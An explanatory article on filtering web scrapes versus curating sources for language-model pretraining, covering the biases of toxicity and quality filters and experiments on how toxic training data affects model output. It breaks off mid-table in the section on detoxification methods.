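# Filtering a web scrape or curating a collection first: how training data shapes a language model's values

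## What is the difference between filtering a web scrape and curating a collection?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers make one by tuning a neural network, which is essentially a very long list of adjustable numbers, on an enormous body of writing until it predicts well what comes next. They can get that writing in two broad ways. Under *filtering*, they copy a large part of the public web and then remove whatever a rule or a classifier flags. Under *prior curation*, they choose their sources by stated criteria before they collect any text. The choice affects how well the model writes and how much it knows. It may also affect what the model treats as normal, admirable or shameful, because text is full of such judgements and a model picks them up as it learns to predict text.

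### How predicting words teaches norms

Training runs in stages, and the first and by far the largest is *pretraining*. Software splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token given the tokens before it, written p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁), and training adjusts the model's parameters slightly to make the actual next token more probable. After trillions of tokens, the result is a *base model*, which can continue a recipe or an argument but has no particular tendency to be helpful. Many developers finish pretraining with *midtraining*, a shorter stage on higher-quality or specialised text. *Post-training* then turns the base model into an assistant through fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset), training on people's preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring behaviour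 more frequent.

During pretraining, a language model learns norms by predicting text, without anyone telling it what is right or wrong. This works because a writer's next word depends on who is writing, where, and what they think of the subject. Suppose a text begins "I read my sister's diary while she was out". On an advice forum most replies will scold the writer, and in a comic novel the sister will probably walk in. A model that predicts both well has learned something about who says what in which setting, and who disapproves. It learns that Lisbon is in Portugal the same way, and the training procedure doesn't separate norms from facts.

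*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of an office story that a base model completed. Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a senior post, and David, who secretly wants it himself, writes a lukewarm reference. Continuing a story like that requires some model of what each character wants and believes.

The idea is a few years older. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) tested it on a toy encyclopedia with three types of author. One believes a set of propositions A, another believes a different set B, and a third believes everything in both, contradictions included. Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten propositions, each by a single author and none labeled with the author's type, and trained a small network on them. When the network wrote articles, 31% fitted an A author, 33% fitted a B author, and the rest fitted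 only the author who believes everything. A linear readout of the network's internal state at the fifth token recovered the author's type with 98% accuracy. Setting the initial state to the average for A articles made the network produce A propositions 89% of the time. The encyclopedia and the network's output both contain contradictions overall, but within any one article the network infers the author's type and continues accordingly.

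Real text is far messier than lists of ten propositions, and Andreas claimed only that the models of the time did this sometimes and partially. But Andreas also describes an experiment on real product reviews, in which a network was trained on 82 million reviews without their star ratings. A single unit inside the network predicted with 92% accuracy whether a review was favourable.

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a *persona* as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents. It concludes that if post-training assembles the assistant from fragments of many speakers, the assistant's values come from whatever those fragments happened to contain. This account of post-training is still a hypothesis, and Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete it is.

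*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence on timing. The researchers studied OLMo-3-7B, an open model with public snapshots from throughout its pretraining. They had each snapshot write about a character with a given trait and about one without it, then took the difference between the average internal activations. Adding this difference, called a direction, back during generation pushes the text towards the trait. Usable directions existed after 0.22% of pretraining. The direction for "evil" reached full strength within about 12 billion tokens, while the one for humour had barely emerged by the end. The researchers attribute this to how common and how simple each trait is in the data. A direction for evil means the model can portray an evil character, which is separate from whether the assistant behaves badly,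 although the word "values" is often used for both.

### Knowing, expressing, acting

A model can know about norms, express them, or act on them as an assistant, and these come apart in practice.

Language models know everyday American norms very well. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) combined 37 behaviours with 15 situations (crying on a bus, laughing at a job interview) and had 555 Americans each rate how appropriate a share of the combinations were. GPT-4.5 estimated the average ratings more accurately than any participant. The comparison somewhat favours the model, because it had to guess the average while the participants gave their own ratings. GPT-4.5 also made some odd mistakes. For example, it estimated the rating for reading in church at 2.73 on a scale from 0 to 9, while people rated it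 6.43. Still, three later models beat between 96% and 98.7% of the participants, so the problems with current systems probably don't come from ignorance of these norms.

Expressing values includes both what a model endorses when asked and what its text conveys unasked, such as contempt or insult. Acting on them means what the assistant does or recommends when something is at stake and nobody has mentioned values. *Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) compared the two. It gave ten leading models a standard questionnaire about personal values, then 3,000 dilemmas from Reddit, each with sets of four possible actions that represented different values. When the researchers named a value and asked which action fitted it, the four models in that test chose correctly 88.7% of the time on average. Yet the values that models claimed on the questionnaire correlated only 0.32 with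 the ones their choices favoured. The correlation for people was 0.41, so the gap is hardly unique to machines, and a profile of only ten values is a rough measure.

Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, found a similar gap in freely written advice. They scored how well the values GPT-4o said it would encourage matched the values in its reply, on a scale where 1 is perfect and random labels get about 0.30. GPT-4o got 0.45, and 0.42 when it reasoned first. Two of the three other models also did worse with reasoning, while Gemini-3-Flash did slightly better. Giving advice is closer to acting than answering a questionnaire is, but it still differs considerably from working as an assistant with access to somebody's files.

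A model's *disposition* is what it tends to do or endorse, as distinct from what it knows or can do. A change to the training data might alter a model's knowledge but not its disposition, or the reverse, so evidence about one is not conclusive about the other.

### From crawl to retained text

Filtering usually starts from Common Crawl, a public scrape of the web that has been running for well over a decade. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (Penedo, Malartic and colleagues, 2023) describes one filtering pipeline in enough detail to trace a page through it.

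1. A blocklist of 4.6 million domains, together with a score for suspect words in the web address, removes fraudulent and adult sites before anyone processes their text.
2. A tool extracts the main text without menus and advertisements, and a language classifier discards pages that score below 0.65 for every language, along with pages not in English. About 48% of the original documents remain.
3. Simple rules throw out pages that repeat themselves or consist mostly of symbols and keywords, and strip stray lines such as counts of "likes". That leaves 23%.
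4. Deduplication compares compact fingerprints of documents to find near copies, and separately looks for long passages that match exactly. In the end the pipeline has removed nearly 90% of what it started with. Five trillion tokens survive.

The order and the filters both vary between developers. Penedo and colleagues used no machine-learned filter except for language identification because they feared adding bias. They had found that common blocklists blocked popular blogging platforms, and that rules based on single words can easily block medical and legal pages.

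Many other pipelines do add a classifier. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes filters that define what to remove from filters that define what to keep. A quality classifier that defines what to keep favours pages that resemble a reference set, typically Wikipedia and books. A *toxicity classifier* scores text for insult, hate or abuse to define what to remove. The one that Longpre and colleagues used, Perspective API, was trained on forum comments labelled by human annotators, and gives each document a score from 0 to 1. The developer picks a *threshold* and removes every document that scores above it. The tool's documentation suggests thresholds from 0.3 to 0.9, depending on the purpose.

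Two measures describe how well such a filter works:

- precision = unwanted documents flagged ÷ all documents flagged
- recall = unwanted documents flagged ÷ all unwanted documents

In an invented example, a filter runs on a million pages, 10,000 of them abusive. At a threshold of 0.9, it flags 5,000 pages, of which 4,500 are abusive. Precision is 90%, but recall is only 45%, so more than half of the abusive pages stay in. At 0.3, it flags 30,000 pages, of which 9,000 are abusive. Recall rises to 90%, but precision drops to 30% because the filter also removes 21,000 harmless pages. That is only about 2% of all the harmless pages, but abuse is so rare in this example that these mistakes outnumber the abusive pages it catches.

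Both measures also require knowing which pages are truly unwanted, and nobody knows that at the scale of the web. Longpre and colleagues say that "toxic" in their work means only that a document triggered the classifier.

### From criteria to collection

The procedure for prior curation comes largely from archives. *Lessons from Archives* (Jo and Gebru, 2019) describes how the Hoover Archives at Stanford take in material. A mission statement sets the subjects of concern, and a more specific collection policy sets what to collect, what to leave and where to look. Archivists then appraise each candidate source for relevance, rarity and authenticity before they process individual documents, and they still discard some of those for privacy or irrelevance. Committees handle the mission statement and collection policy, professional staff handle the appraisal and processing, and the archive keeps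 a record of the decisions.

A language model's developer also has to check the rights to a page, because being able to reach it does not give permission to copy it. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) describes a large collection of openly licensed text whose makers rejected sources when they doubted that the licence came from the copyright holder.

Jo and Gebru applied the archival method to WebText, the dataset OpenAI used to train its 2019 model GPT-2. WebText contains some 8 million documents that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three net upvotes. Jo and Gebru wrote the mission statement it never had, which was in effect to collect whatever Reddit users found worth sharing. They then drafted one for a companion collection of English from people in the United States who seldom write online. That statement leads to a list of whom to look for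 (older people, rural communities, immigrant neighbourhoods, places with little internet access). The list in turn leads to ways of gathering text that a crawl would miss, however good its filter, such as asking community archives for material or sending staff to record oral histories.

Filtering a web scrape keeps every page unless something removes it, while curating a collection includes only the sources someone chooses. Filters also tend to process billions of documents one at a time, most of which no person sees, whereas curators tend to judge a few dozen sources that another person could inspect.

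### The original arguments

Jo and Gebru criticized machine learning in 2019 for collecting data based on availability. They called this *laissez-faire* collection and placed it at one end of a scale, with curated archives at the "interventionist" end. Community archives, which let the people they document control their own material, fall in between. Easily available text reflects the inequalities of the society that produced it and over-represents people who are online. Jo and Gebru recommended more curation but conceded that it takes time and money, that nobody had tried it at the size machine learning needs, and that it concentrates power in the curators.

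In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Bender, Gebru and colleagues argued that even a very large web scrape can be unrepresentative. They cited surveys in which 67% of Reddit's users in the United States were men and at most 15% of Wikipedia's editors were women or girls. They argued that harassment drives some groups off the large platforms, that crawlers are less likely to reach the blogs where those groups do write because few sites link to them, and that filters such as the word list used for the C4 dataset remove some of what is left. They concluded that dominant views, including racist and misogynistic ones, end up over-represented. The figures on who takes part are clear enough, but they inferred which views prevail in the data and did not measure it.

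They also argued that a dataset can grow too large for anyone to document after the fact. I think this argument has aged better, given how little the field still publishes about its data.

Bender and colleagues called this "documentation debt" and advised developers to budget for documentation from the start and collect only as much text as that budget covers. They also warned of "value-lock", where a model keeps repeating the norms of its training text after society's norms have changed. That concern applies at least as strongly to a curated collection with many old books.

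The main argument for broad scraping was that it yields more text. WebText was meant to be large and varied, and Jo and Gebru infer that low cost mattered too. In 2023, Penedo and colleagues cited an estimate that a model as large as GPT-3 (175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers) needs at least 3,500 billion tokens for efficient training, ten times what the largest public English datasets then held. Curated sources each need special handling and yield little text, and licensed ones bring legal trouble. Penedo and colleagues then showed that models trained only on their filtered web text beat models trained on the Pile, a well-known curated mixture, with the same amount of compute. That result undercut the belief that good models need hand-picked text, but it compared scores on standard tasks and did not measure the models' values.

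### A range, and what varies along it

Most real datasets combine filtering and curation. BERT, a Google model from 2018, came close to pure curation. Its developers used Wikipedia and a corpus of books and applied no filter for harmful content. The Pile's makers picked 22 sources and rejected others as too toxic or explicit, but one of the 22 was a filtered web crawl. For the BLOOM model, language researchers met at hackathons to list acceptable web domains, and BLOOM's developers crawled these for part of the training text. Even the Common Pile passes through toxicity classifiers and deduplication before training. Penedo and colleagues left Wikipedia and similar sites out of their scrape because they expected developers to combine it with curated collections. Developers who mix the two often *upsample* the curated sources, repeating them so that they make up a larger share of the training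 text.

In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) surveyed 55 technical reports and grouped the methods for keeping out harmful text into eight strategies, including the use of authoritative sources, word lists, classifiers and human-made lists of sites. For many prominent models, including GPT-4 and Claude, they found no description of a strategy.

Where a dataset falls between filtering and curation has several practical consequences. A filter's mistakes can be counted by sampling and reading the discarded pages, but there is no record of a source that no curator thought of. Developers also have to consider whether the web's breadth makes up for the people missing from it, and whether a curated collection can be broad enough to train a capable model. Curation takes more staff time, while scraped datasets tend to go undocumented. Curators can publish their criteria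 for others to dispute, but they have considerable power in setting them. Choosing a filter threshold of 0.3 or 0.9 is just as much a decision about what belongs, and usually a less visible one. The hardest question is how the choice of training data affects the model's knowledge, the tone of its text and its conduct as an assistant.

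## What do toxicity filters remove besides toxic text?

Toxicity filters also remove a lot of harmless text, especially text that comes from or mentions certain groups of people. Biased classifiers cause some of this, but the rest follows from arithmetic and would happen even with a fairly good classifier.

### When the target is rare

Suppose 1% of the documents in a hypothetical crawl of 1,000,000 are toxic. A classifier that catches 90% of the toxic documents and wrongly flags 3% of the rest would remove 9,000 toxic documents and 29,700 harmless ones. About 77% of the removed documents would be harmless, and 1,000 toxic documents would remain in the crawl.

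More generally, let p be the share of documents that are toxic, r the filter's recall, and f its false-positive rate, the share of harmless documents that it wrongly flags. Then

precision = rp ÷ (rp + f(1 − p))

To reach 90% precision in this example, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 3% to about 0.1%. The example assumes that 1% of documents are toxic, which is a realistic order of magnitude. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) reports that 0.6% of documents in the C4 dataset and 4.3% of those in GPT-2's training data score at least 0.5 on Perspective API.

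Some developers decide in advance what share of documents to remove. *Apertus* (2025) is an openly documented multilingual model. Its developers discarded the 5% of documents with the highest toxicity scores in each of nine languages. If 1% of the documents in one of those languages were toxic, four fifths of the discarded documents would be non-toxic even if the scores ranked every document correctly.

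A developer might reasonably accept this, since the web is huge and losing 3% of its harmless text matters little. The mistakes are a bigger problem when they are concentrated in one kind of text. Suppose 20,000 of the million documents are in one dialect. They are no more toxic than the others, but the classifier wrongly flags 20% of the harmless ones. It then removes 3,960 harmless and 180 toxic documents in that dialect, or 20.7% of them, compared with 3.9% of all other documents. This disparity is hard to see in the total number of documents removed, which rises only from 38,700 to about 42,000.

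### What one word list removed

The makers of C4, a dataset built from a 2019 crawl, dropped every document that contained even one word from a list of "bad" words. The list was originally compiled to keep a search engine's autocomplete suggestions clean. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the dataset without this filter to see what it had removed.

The list removed less than 8% of the documents (from 395 million to 365 million) but 21% of the tokens (from 198 billion to 156 billion). So the removed documents were on average more than three times as long as the ones that stayed, presumably because a long page is more likely to contain a listed word. When Dodge and colleagues grouped 100,000 of the removed documents by topic, only 31% fell into groups that were largely sexual. Other groups dealt with medicine, science, law and politics.

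The list was more likely to remove mentions of sexual orientations than mentions of racial and ethnic groups. In a small hand-checked sample, 22% of the removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" and 36% of those that mentioned "gay" were inoffensive or nonsexual. Most of these removals were correct, but the list also deleted discussions of same-sex marriage.

The best-known result is that the word list removed 42% of the documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. A statistical model built from geolocated tweets and census data estimated which dialect each document most resembled.

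Those figures depend on the dialect model, which is rather unreliable on web pages. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, asked three native speakers of African American English to read C4 pages that the same model had assigned to their dialect. The speakers found identifiable features of the dialect in fewer than half of the pages, and in only 23% of those the model had labeled with the highest confidence. Many of the pages without such features were lists of search terms and names of musicians. The 42% therefore describes a mixture of real dialect and junk that resembles it.

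Newer filters show the same tendency. Deas and colleagues ran 16 automated language, toxicity and quality filters on web text, and 13 were more likely to remove African American English than White mainstream English. The same caveat applies to how the researchers identified the dialect.

### How classifiers pick up the bias

A toxicity classifier weighs a whole passage, unlike a word list, but it can still misjudge harmless text because of faults in the human-labelled comments it learns from. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) point out in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* that annotators who don't know African American English often mistake it for abuse. They also note that a lot of real abuse targets minorities, so words such as "gay" and "Muslim" are overrepresented in toxic comments, and a classifier can learn to treat the words themselves as signs of toxicity.

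Xu and colleagues used labels of this kind to detoxify GPT-2 after pretraining, partly by fine-tuning it and partly by steering its output. They then measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among at each step. Under one steering method, perplexity rose by a factor of 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-aligned English and 4.3 on harmless tweets that mention minorities. Some of the rise occurred because the method had learned from comments but was tested on tweets, although this mismatch applied to both sets.

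Filtering before pretraining has a similar effect. Welbl and colleagues trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on C4 after removing every document that scored above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05 on Perspective API, which left 85%, 57% and 22% of the documents. Only 0.6% of C4 scores 0.5 or higher, but even the mildest threshold removed 15%, so the experiment mostly shows the effects of aggressive filtering. They measured loss, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A higher loss means worse predictions.

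Filtering raised loss on every kind of text, but raised it more for sentences about women than about men, more for sentences about ethnic minorities than about European Americans, and more for tweets in African American English than for White-aligned tweets. The unfiltered model had nearly equal loss on sentences about male and female actors (3.412 and 3.414), so the filter created the gender gap. Among the ethnic groups, sentences about Hispanic Americans had been the easiest to predict, and their loss rose the most.

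Welbl and colleagues also had people rate what the models wrote. After strong detoxification, most of the outputs that Perspective API scored above 0.75 were harmless according to the raters. Of the most heavily filtered model's outputs that scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay". The base rate matters here too, because as real toxicity becomes rarer, mistakes make up more of what a classifier flags.

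### Quality filters and whose writing they prefer

Quality filters usually remove far more text than toxicity filters do. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the quality filter that OpenAI had described for GPT-3, a simple classifier that separates Wikipedia, books and pages popular on Reddit from random pages of Common Crawl. They ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers. The writers are of similar age and write for similar readers, but they live in very different places.

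Articles from larger schools, and from wealthier, more educated and more urban areas, scored higher, though each effect was modest. Where home values were twice as high, the average score was one percentage point higher, and all the factors together explained only about 14% of the variation between schools. Subject matter had a much larger effect. Opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than pieces about food. Articles that used "I" or "you" scored about 5 points lower. The scores were unrelated to accuracy, since articles from news sites with poor fact-checking records scored as well as those from reliable ones.

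Gururangan and colleagues call a preference like this a *language ideology*, an often unspoken belief about whose language is proper. They argue that nobody can build a corpus without one. This applies to curated collections too. Archives, which Jo and Gebru proposed as a model for machine learning, have in the past favoured colonial voices over colonised ones.

Quality filters may harm some groups more than toxicity filters do. *SLAyiNG* (2025), a dataset of queer slang, also examines the open OLMo models and their training data, Dolma. How well the models predicted a slang term correlated with the quality scores of sentences that used it, but not significantly with their toxicity scores. This is only a correlation across terms, but it suggests that auditing toxicity filters alone can lead people to blame the wrong step.

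### Seven filters on the same pages

Most of this early work looked at one filter at a time, each on different text, which makes the results hard to compare. Stranisci and Hardmeier followed their survey of technical reports with an experiment that ran seven filters on the same pages:

- two word lists, namely the mostly sexual one behind C4 and a list of slurs derived from the Hatebase lexicon
- three toxicity classifiers, namely Perspective API with a threshold of 0.8, the profanity-check program that the Pile's makers used, and the classifier used for Dolma
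- two quality classifiers, one with Wikipedia as its reference for good text and the other with OpenWebText, a copy of GPT-2's training data

The researchers took five samples of about 103,000 English documents each from Common Crawl's August 2024 snapshot. Software found people's names in the documents, matched them to Wikipedia titles, and looked up each person in a database that lists the gender and origin of 10.8 million people. This gave about 128,000 mentions per sample, which they sorted into four groups. The "post-colonial" group covers people from formerly colonised countries and minorities in Western ones, such as African Americans. The researchers then calculated the share of each group's mentions that each filter would remove.

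| | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions before filtering | 85,276 | 22,185 | 15,272 | 5,292 |
| C4 word list | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Hatebase word list | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Perspective API | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| Dolma's classifier | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| profanity-check | 0.21% | 0.89% | 0.22% | 0.52% |
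| Quality (Wikipedia) | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
| Quality (OpenWebText) | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

With each of the five toxicity filters, one of the two groups of women lost the largest share of its mentions. The program profanity-check removed mentions of Western women at about four times the rate for Western men. Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that these filters systematically worsen women's underrepresentation.

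The direction is clear, but the effect on the whole dataset is small. In the table, women account for 21.5% of all mentions before filtering and 21.2% after the C4 word list, which removes the most of the five. The imbalance already present in the web text is many times larger than any these filters add. The OpenWebText quality filter raises women's share to almost 25%, because it removes more mentions of men.

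Some of the difference also arises because the filters removed pages they were meant to remove. Among Western women, the occupation they removed most often was pornographic actor, which was not among the five most common before filtering. Among men, the removed occupations were similar to the original ones. Stranisci and Hardmeier grant that removing such pages isn't necessarily bad, but it means that the removals are concentrated among very specific kinds of people. Among post-colonial women, for example, model was one of the occupations removed most often.

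The filters also differed in what they flagged as harmful. Profanity-check flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that Dolma's classifier flagged. The C4 list mostly caught words like "porn" and "nude", while the most common matches for the Hatebase list included "slave", "blacks" and even "married to". The Wikipedia-based quality filter was a poor substitute for toxicity filtering. It removed about 15% of all sentences but kept more than 90% of those that the toxicity filters had flagged.

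This method only covers people famous enough for Wikipedia, and nobody checked how many of the removed sentences were harmless. A follow-up, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), addressed both gaps. It searched for terms for gender identities and nationalities as well as names, and two linguistics students judged which of 500 sentences they would remove. They would have kept 88.5% of the sentences the filters flagged. One was a reviewer's praise for a Black drag queen character probably modelled on the activist Sylvia Rivera.

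The sample deliberately included many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed, and only two students judged them, so the 88.5% can't be taken as an error rate for the web as a whole. The comparisons between groups are also limited, because they cover only sentences that at least one filter had already flagged. Among these, the C4 word list flagged 76.8% of sentences that mention transgender people and 48.5% of those that mention cisgender people. The Hatebase list flagged slightly less of the transgender group (3.5% against 5.7%) because it has no slurs for transgender people.

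### Text about harm

These mistakes matter for values because a model learns norms largely from text in which people react to bad conduct. A court report on a hate crime, a survivor's memoir and a forum thread urging someone to leave a violent partner all contain words that a toxicity filter looks for. Hateful text can avoid those words by being polite or, as Dodge and colleagues point out, by using innuendo. A filter could easily keep a calm essay arguing that gay people make unfit parents and remove an angry reply that quotes a slur.

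Both the threshold and the definition of toxicity behind the scores are judgements about what belongs. Perspective API defines toxicity as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language that is likely to drive someone out of a discussion. This definition suits the tool's purpose of moderating forums, but what counts as rude depends on who is talking. Some groups use words among themselves that would be slurs from anyone else. Removing those conversations deletes the speech of people the filter was supposed to protect, so outsiders write a larger share of the remaining text about them. The audits measured text and predictions, so how much this changes a model's values is still a matter of inference until separate tests measure filtering's effect on behaviour.

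One response is to label text about harm separately from harmful text. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) sorted pages into Safe, Topical and Toxic for each of five kinds of harm. A guide to recovering from an eating disorder is Topical, while a page that promotes anorexia is Toxic. They wrote detailed instructions for GPT-4o to apply these labels and tested it on 491 pages that two experts had labelled. For the Toxic label, it improved on Perspective API mainly by finding more of the harmful text, with recall of 0.79 compared with 0.51 on the same pages. Its precision was 0.87, compared with 0.80 for Perspective API.

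GPT-4o then labeled three million pages. Toxic pages made up 4.1% of Common Crawl and 2.1% of C4, while Topical pages made up 3.4% and 6.8%. C4 therefore has about three pages that discuss harm for every toxic page, so a filter that confuses the two could remove more discussion of harm than toxic text.

Running GPT-4o on trillions of tokens would be expensive, so Mendu and colleagues also trained a small classifier, HarmFormer, to imitate its labels. For hate and violence, its precision was only 0.59 and its recall 0.44. Most of its false positives were pages that report someone's hateful statement without endorsing it, even though the labels were meant to distinguish reporting from endorsement. Precision on a real crawl could be considerably lower because the 491 test pages contained a far larger share of toxic text than the web does, although they also included an unusual number of hard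 cases.

### Better classifiers and reweighting

Welbl and colleagues thought that less biased classifiers might remove toxic text without reducing coverage of minorities. Developers can at least test their classifiers for bias. Dolma's creators checked theirs on several English dialects, which Stranisci and Hardmeier call a rare exception. Better labels would also help, particularly labels from annotators who know the dialect.

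Even people who know the dialect can disagree about what to remove. The three native speakers who worked with Deas and colleagues largely agreed on whether a text sounded like a native speaker's. They hardly agreed on whether it would be appropriate for a model to write, and their agreement on whether it reinforced a stereotype was no better than chance. A developer who trains a classifier on such labels still has to decide whose judgement to follow.

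Another approach is to accept the filter's mistakes and correct the proportions afterwards. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes how the company did this in 2022 for its image generator. OpenAI used classifiers to remove violent and sexual pictures from hundreds of millions of captioned images. It favoured recall over precision because it thought teaching a model more later would be much easier than making it forget. The filters removed about 5% of the data, most of it harmless. They reduced the frequency of the word "woman" in the captions by 14% and of "man" by 6%.

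OpenAI had noticed the problem by training two versions of an earlier image model. Given the prompt "a ceo", the version trained on unfiltered data produced more men than women, and the one trained on filtered data produced almost only men. OpenAI suspected that pictures of women in the unfiltered data were more often sexualised than pictures of men, and that its classifiers might be biased too.

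To correct this, it trained another classifier to guess whether an image x came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset, and gave each remaining image a weight in training:

w(x) = P(unfiltered | x) ÷ P(filtered | x)

If the classifier gives an image a 0.8 probability of being from the unfiltered data, images like it were four times as common before filtering, so it counts 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4 times in training. OpenAI deliberately kept the classifier weak so that it would learn only the broad categories that the filter had thinned out. A more powerful one might have learned the filter's exact rule. Weighting the images brought the frequencies of "man" and "woman" to within about 1% of their original values and made the model's pictures more like those of the model trained on unfiltered data.

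Reweighting only restores the proportions of the original data, which already had more male executives than female ones. It also gives more weight to the surviving examples, which can differ from the ones the filter removed. Before filtering with the C4 word list, the most common grammatical feature of African American English that Deas and colleagues detected was leaving out "is", as in "he running". After filtering, that feature was far less prominent. Giving more weight to the surviving pages would increase the amount of dialect but keep the distorted mix of grammatical features. OpenAI loosened the filters themselves for its next image generator. According to its *DALL·E 3 System Card*, this gave it more training images and reduced the bias against generating women.

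Loosening a filter can't add text that the crawl never collected. Most of the 16 filters that Deas and colleagues tested were more likely to keep transcripts of everyday conversation in African American English than tweets or song lyrics. But such transcripts are scarce online, so the researchers suspect that the choice of sources affects the dialect's representation more than the filters do.

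## Does a model trained on less toxic text behave less toxically?

A base model trained on less toxic text usually writes less toxic text. It is also worse at recognising toxicity, and in some experiments post-training then did less to reduce the toxicity of its output. Most people use assistants rather than base models, so the effect after post-training matters more, but there is much less evidence about it.

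### What filters did to 28 models

In 2023, Longpre and colleagues pretrained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each, varying the age, sources and filtering of the text. For the filtering experiments, they started from the Pile and from a version of C4 made without its word-list filter, and varied the toxicity and quality filters separately.

To measure how toxic the models' output was, they gave the models prompts about gender, race and religion that tend to draw out abuse, then scored the continuations with Perspective API. To test how well the models could detect toxic text, they fine-tuned each one on labelled examples of offensive and harmless statements. They also fine-tuned the models for question answering and tested them on about 30 datasets.

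Stricter toxicity filters led to less toxic output but worse detection. They also lowered the question-answering scores a little, as the results for C4 show:

| Toxicity filter | Text left | Question answering, compared with no filter |
|---|---|---|
| Removes scores above 0.95 | 98% | +0.2% |
| Removes scores above 0.9 | 95% | −0.7% |
| Removes scores above 0.7 | 86% | −1.2% |
| Removes scores above 0.5 | 76% | −2.0% |
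| Removes scores above 0.3 | 61% | −2.7% |
| Inverse: removes scores below 0.06 | 92% | +1.7% |

The inverse filter in the last row removes the *least* toxic documents. It produced the best toxicity detection on every dataset and also improved question answering, perhaps because the documents it removes include a lot of boilerplate.

Some of the decline in question answering may come from training on less text, as Longpre and colleagues acknowledge. But the amount of text can't be the only factor, because their strictest quality filter left only 46% of C4, and the model trained on what remained still answered questions slightly better than the one trained on the unfiltered text.

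Quality filters also improved toxicity detection, by about 2%, but they made the output more toxic. Documents with high toxicity scores tend to have high quality scores too. Books are the clearest case, since they were the most profane and sexually explicit of the Pile's sources but also among the best written. When Longpre and colleagues left out books, which make up 7% of the Pile, toxic output fell by 6.2% and detection by 1.3%. Leaving out Wikipedia, which makes up only 2%, raised toxic output by 4.2%. Choosing whole sources therefore involves much the same trade-off as setting a filter threshold.

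Perspective API both filtered the training text and scored the output, so politely worded prejudice that it misses would stay in the training data and go unnoticed in the results. The models were base models fine-tuned for single tasks, so the experiments don't show how an assistant would behave.

### Adding 4chan on purpose

Filtering reduces both the toxicity and the amount of text, so their effects are hard to separate. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, avoided this by adding toxic text to a fixed amount of clean text. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on clean text from C4 plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for racist and obscene content. They raised the share of 4chan text from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points, which increased the total from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens.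 They trained each version twice with different random seeds.

Adding 4chan data hardly changed the models' general ability. The versions with more 4chan were also trained on more text overall, so Li and colleagues compared snapshots trained on equal numbers of tokens. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, accuracy was 31.2% with no 4chan, 32.8% with 20% and 31.4% with 25%. Random guessing would score 25%, so these are weak models and the differences between them mean little.

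As expected, the base models' output became more toxic when 4chan data was added to their training. Li and colleagues had the models continue 3,000 prompts from each of two collections. ToxiGen contains harmless and hateful statements about 13 demographic groups, and RealToxicityPrompts contains openings that had led GPT-2 to write something toxic. On a toxicity scale from 0 to 100, the model trained on 10% 4chan data scored 49.5 on ToxiGen, compared with 41.4 for the clean model, and 46.1 on RealToxicityPrompts, compared with 31.2.

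The researchers then trained *probes*, simple linear classifiers that predict from a network's internal activations whether a statement is toxic. They trained one for each of the 384 attention heads, the small units that move information between positions in the text. With 25% 4chan data, the probes were more accurate by about one percentage point on average (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.18). This gain was small, but the number of heads with very accurate probes also grew, and the next step relied on the best heads.

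Li and colleagues next used *activation steering*, the technique Moskvoretskii and colleagues used to push text towards a trait. Here it pushed the 30 best heads away from toxicity along the probes' directions, at three strengths. Li and colleagues also tried a plain instruction to be respectful, supervised fine-tuning on example answers, and DPO, a form of preference training on pairs of better and worse answers. The table gives toxicity scores and, in the last two columns, the loss on ordinary web text.

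| Method | ToxiGen, clean | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, clean | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan | Loss, clean | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Instruction | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
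| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
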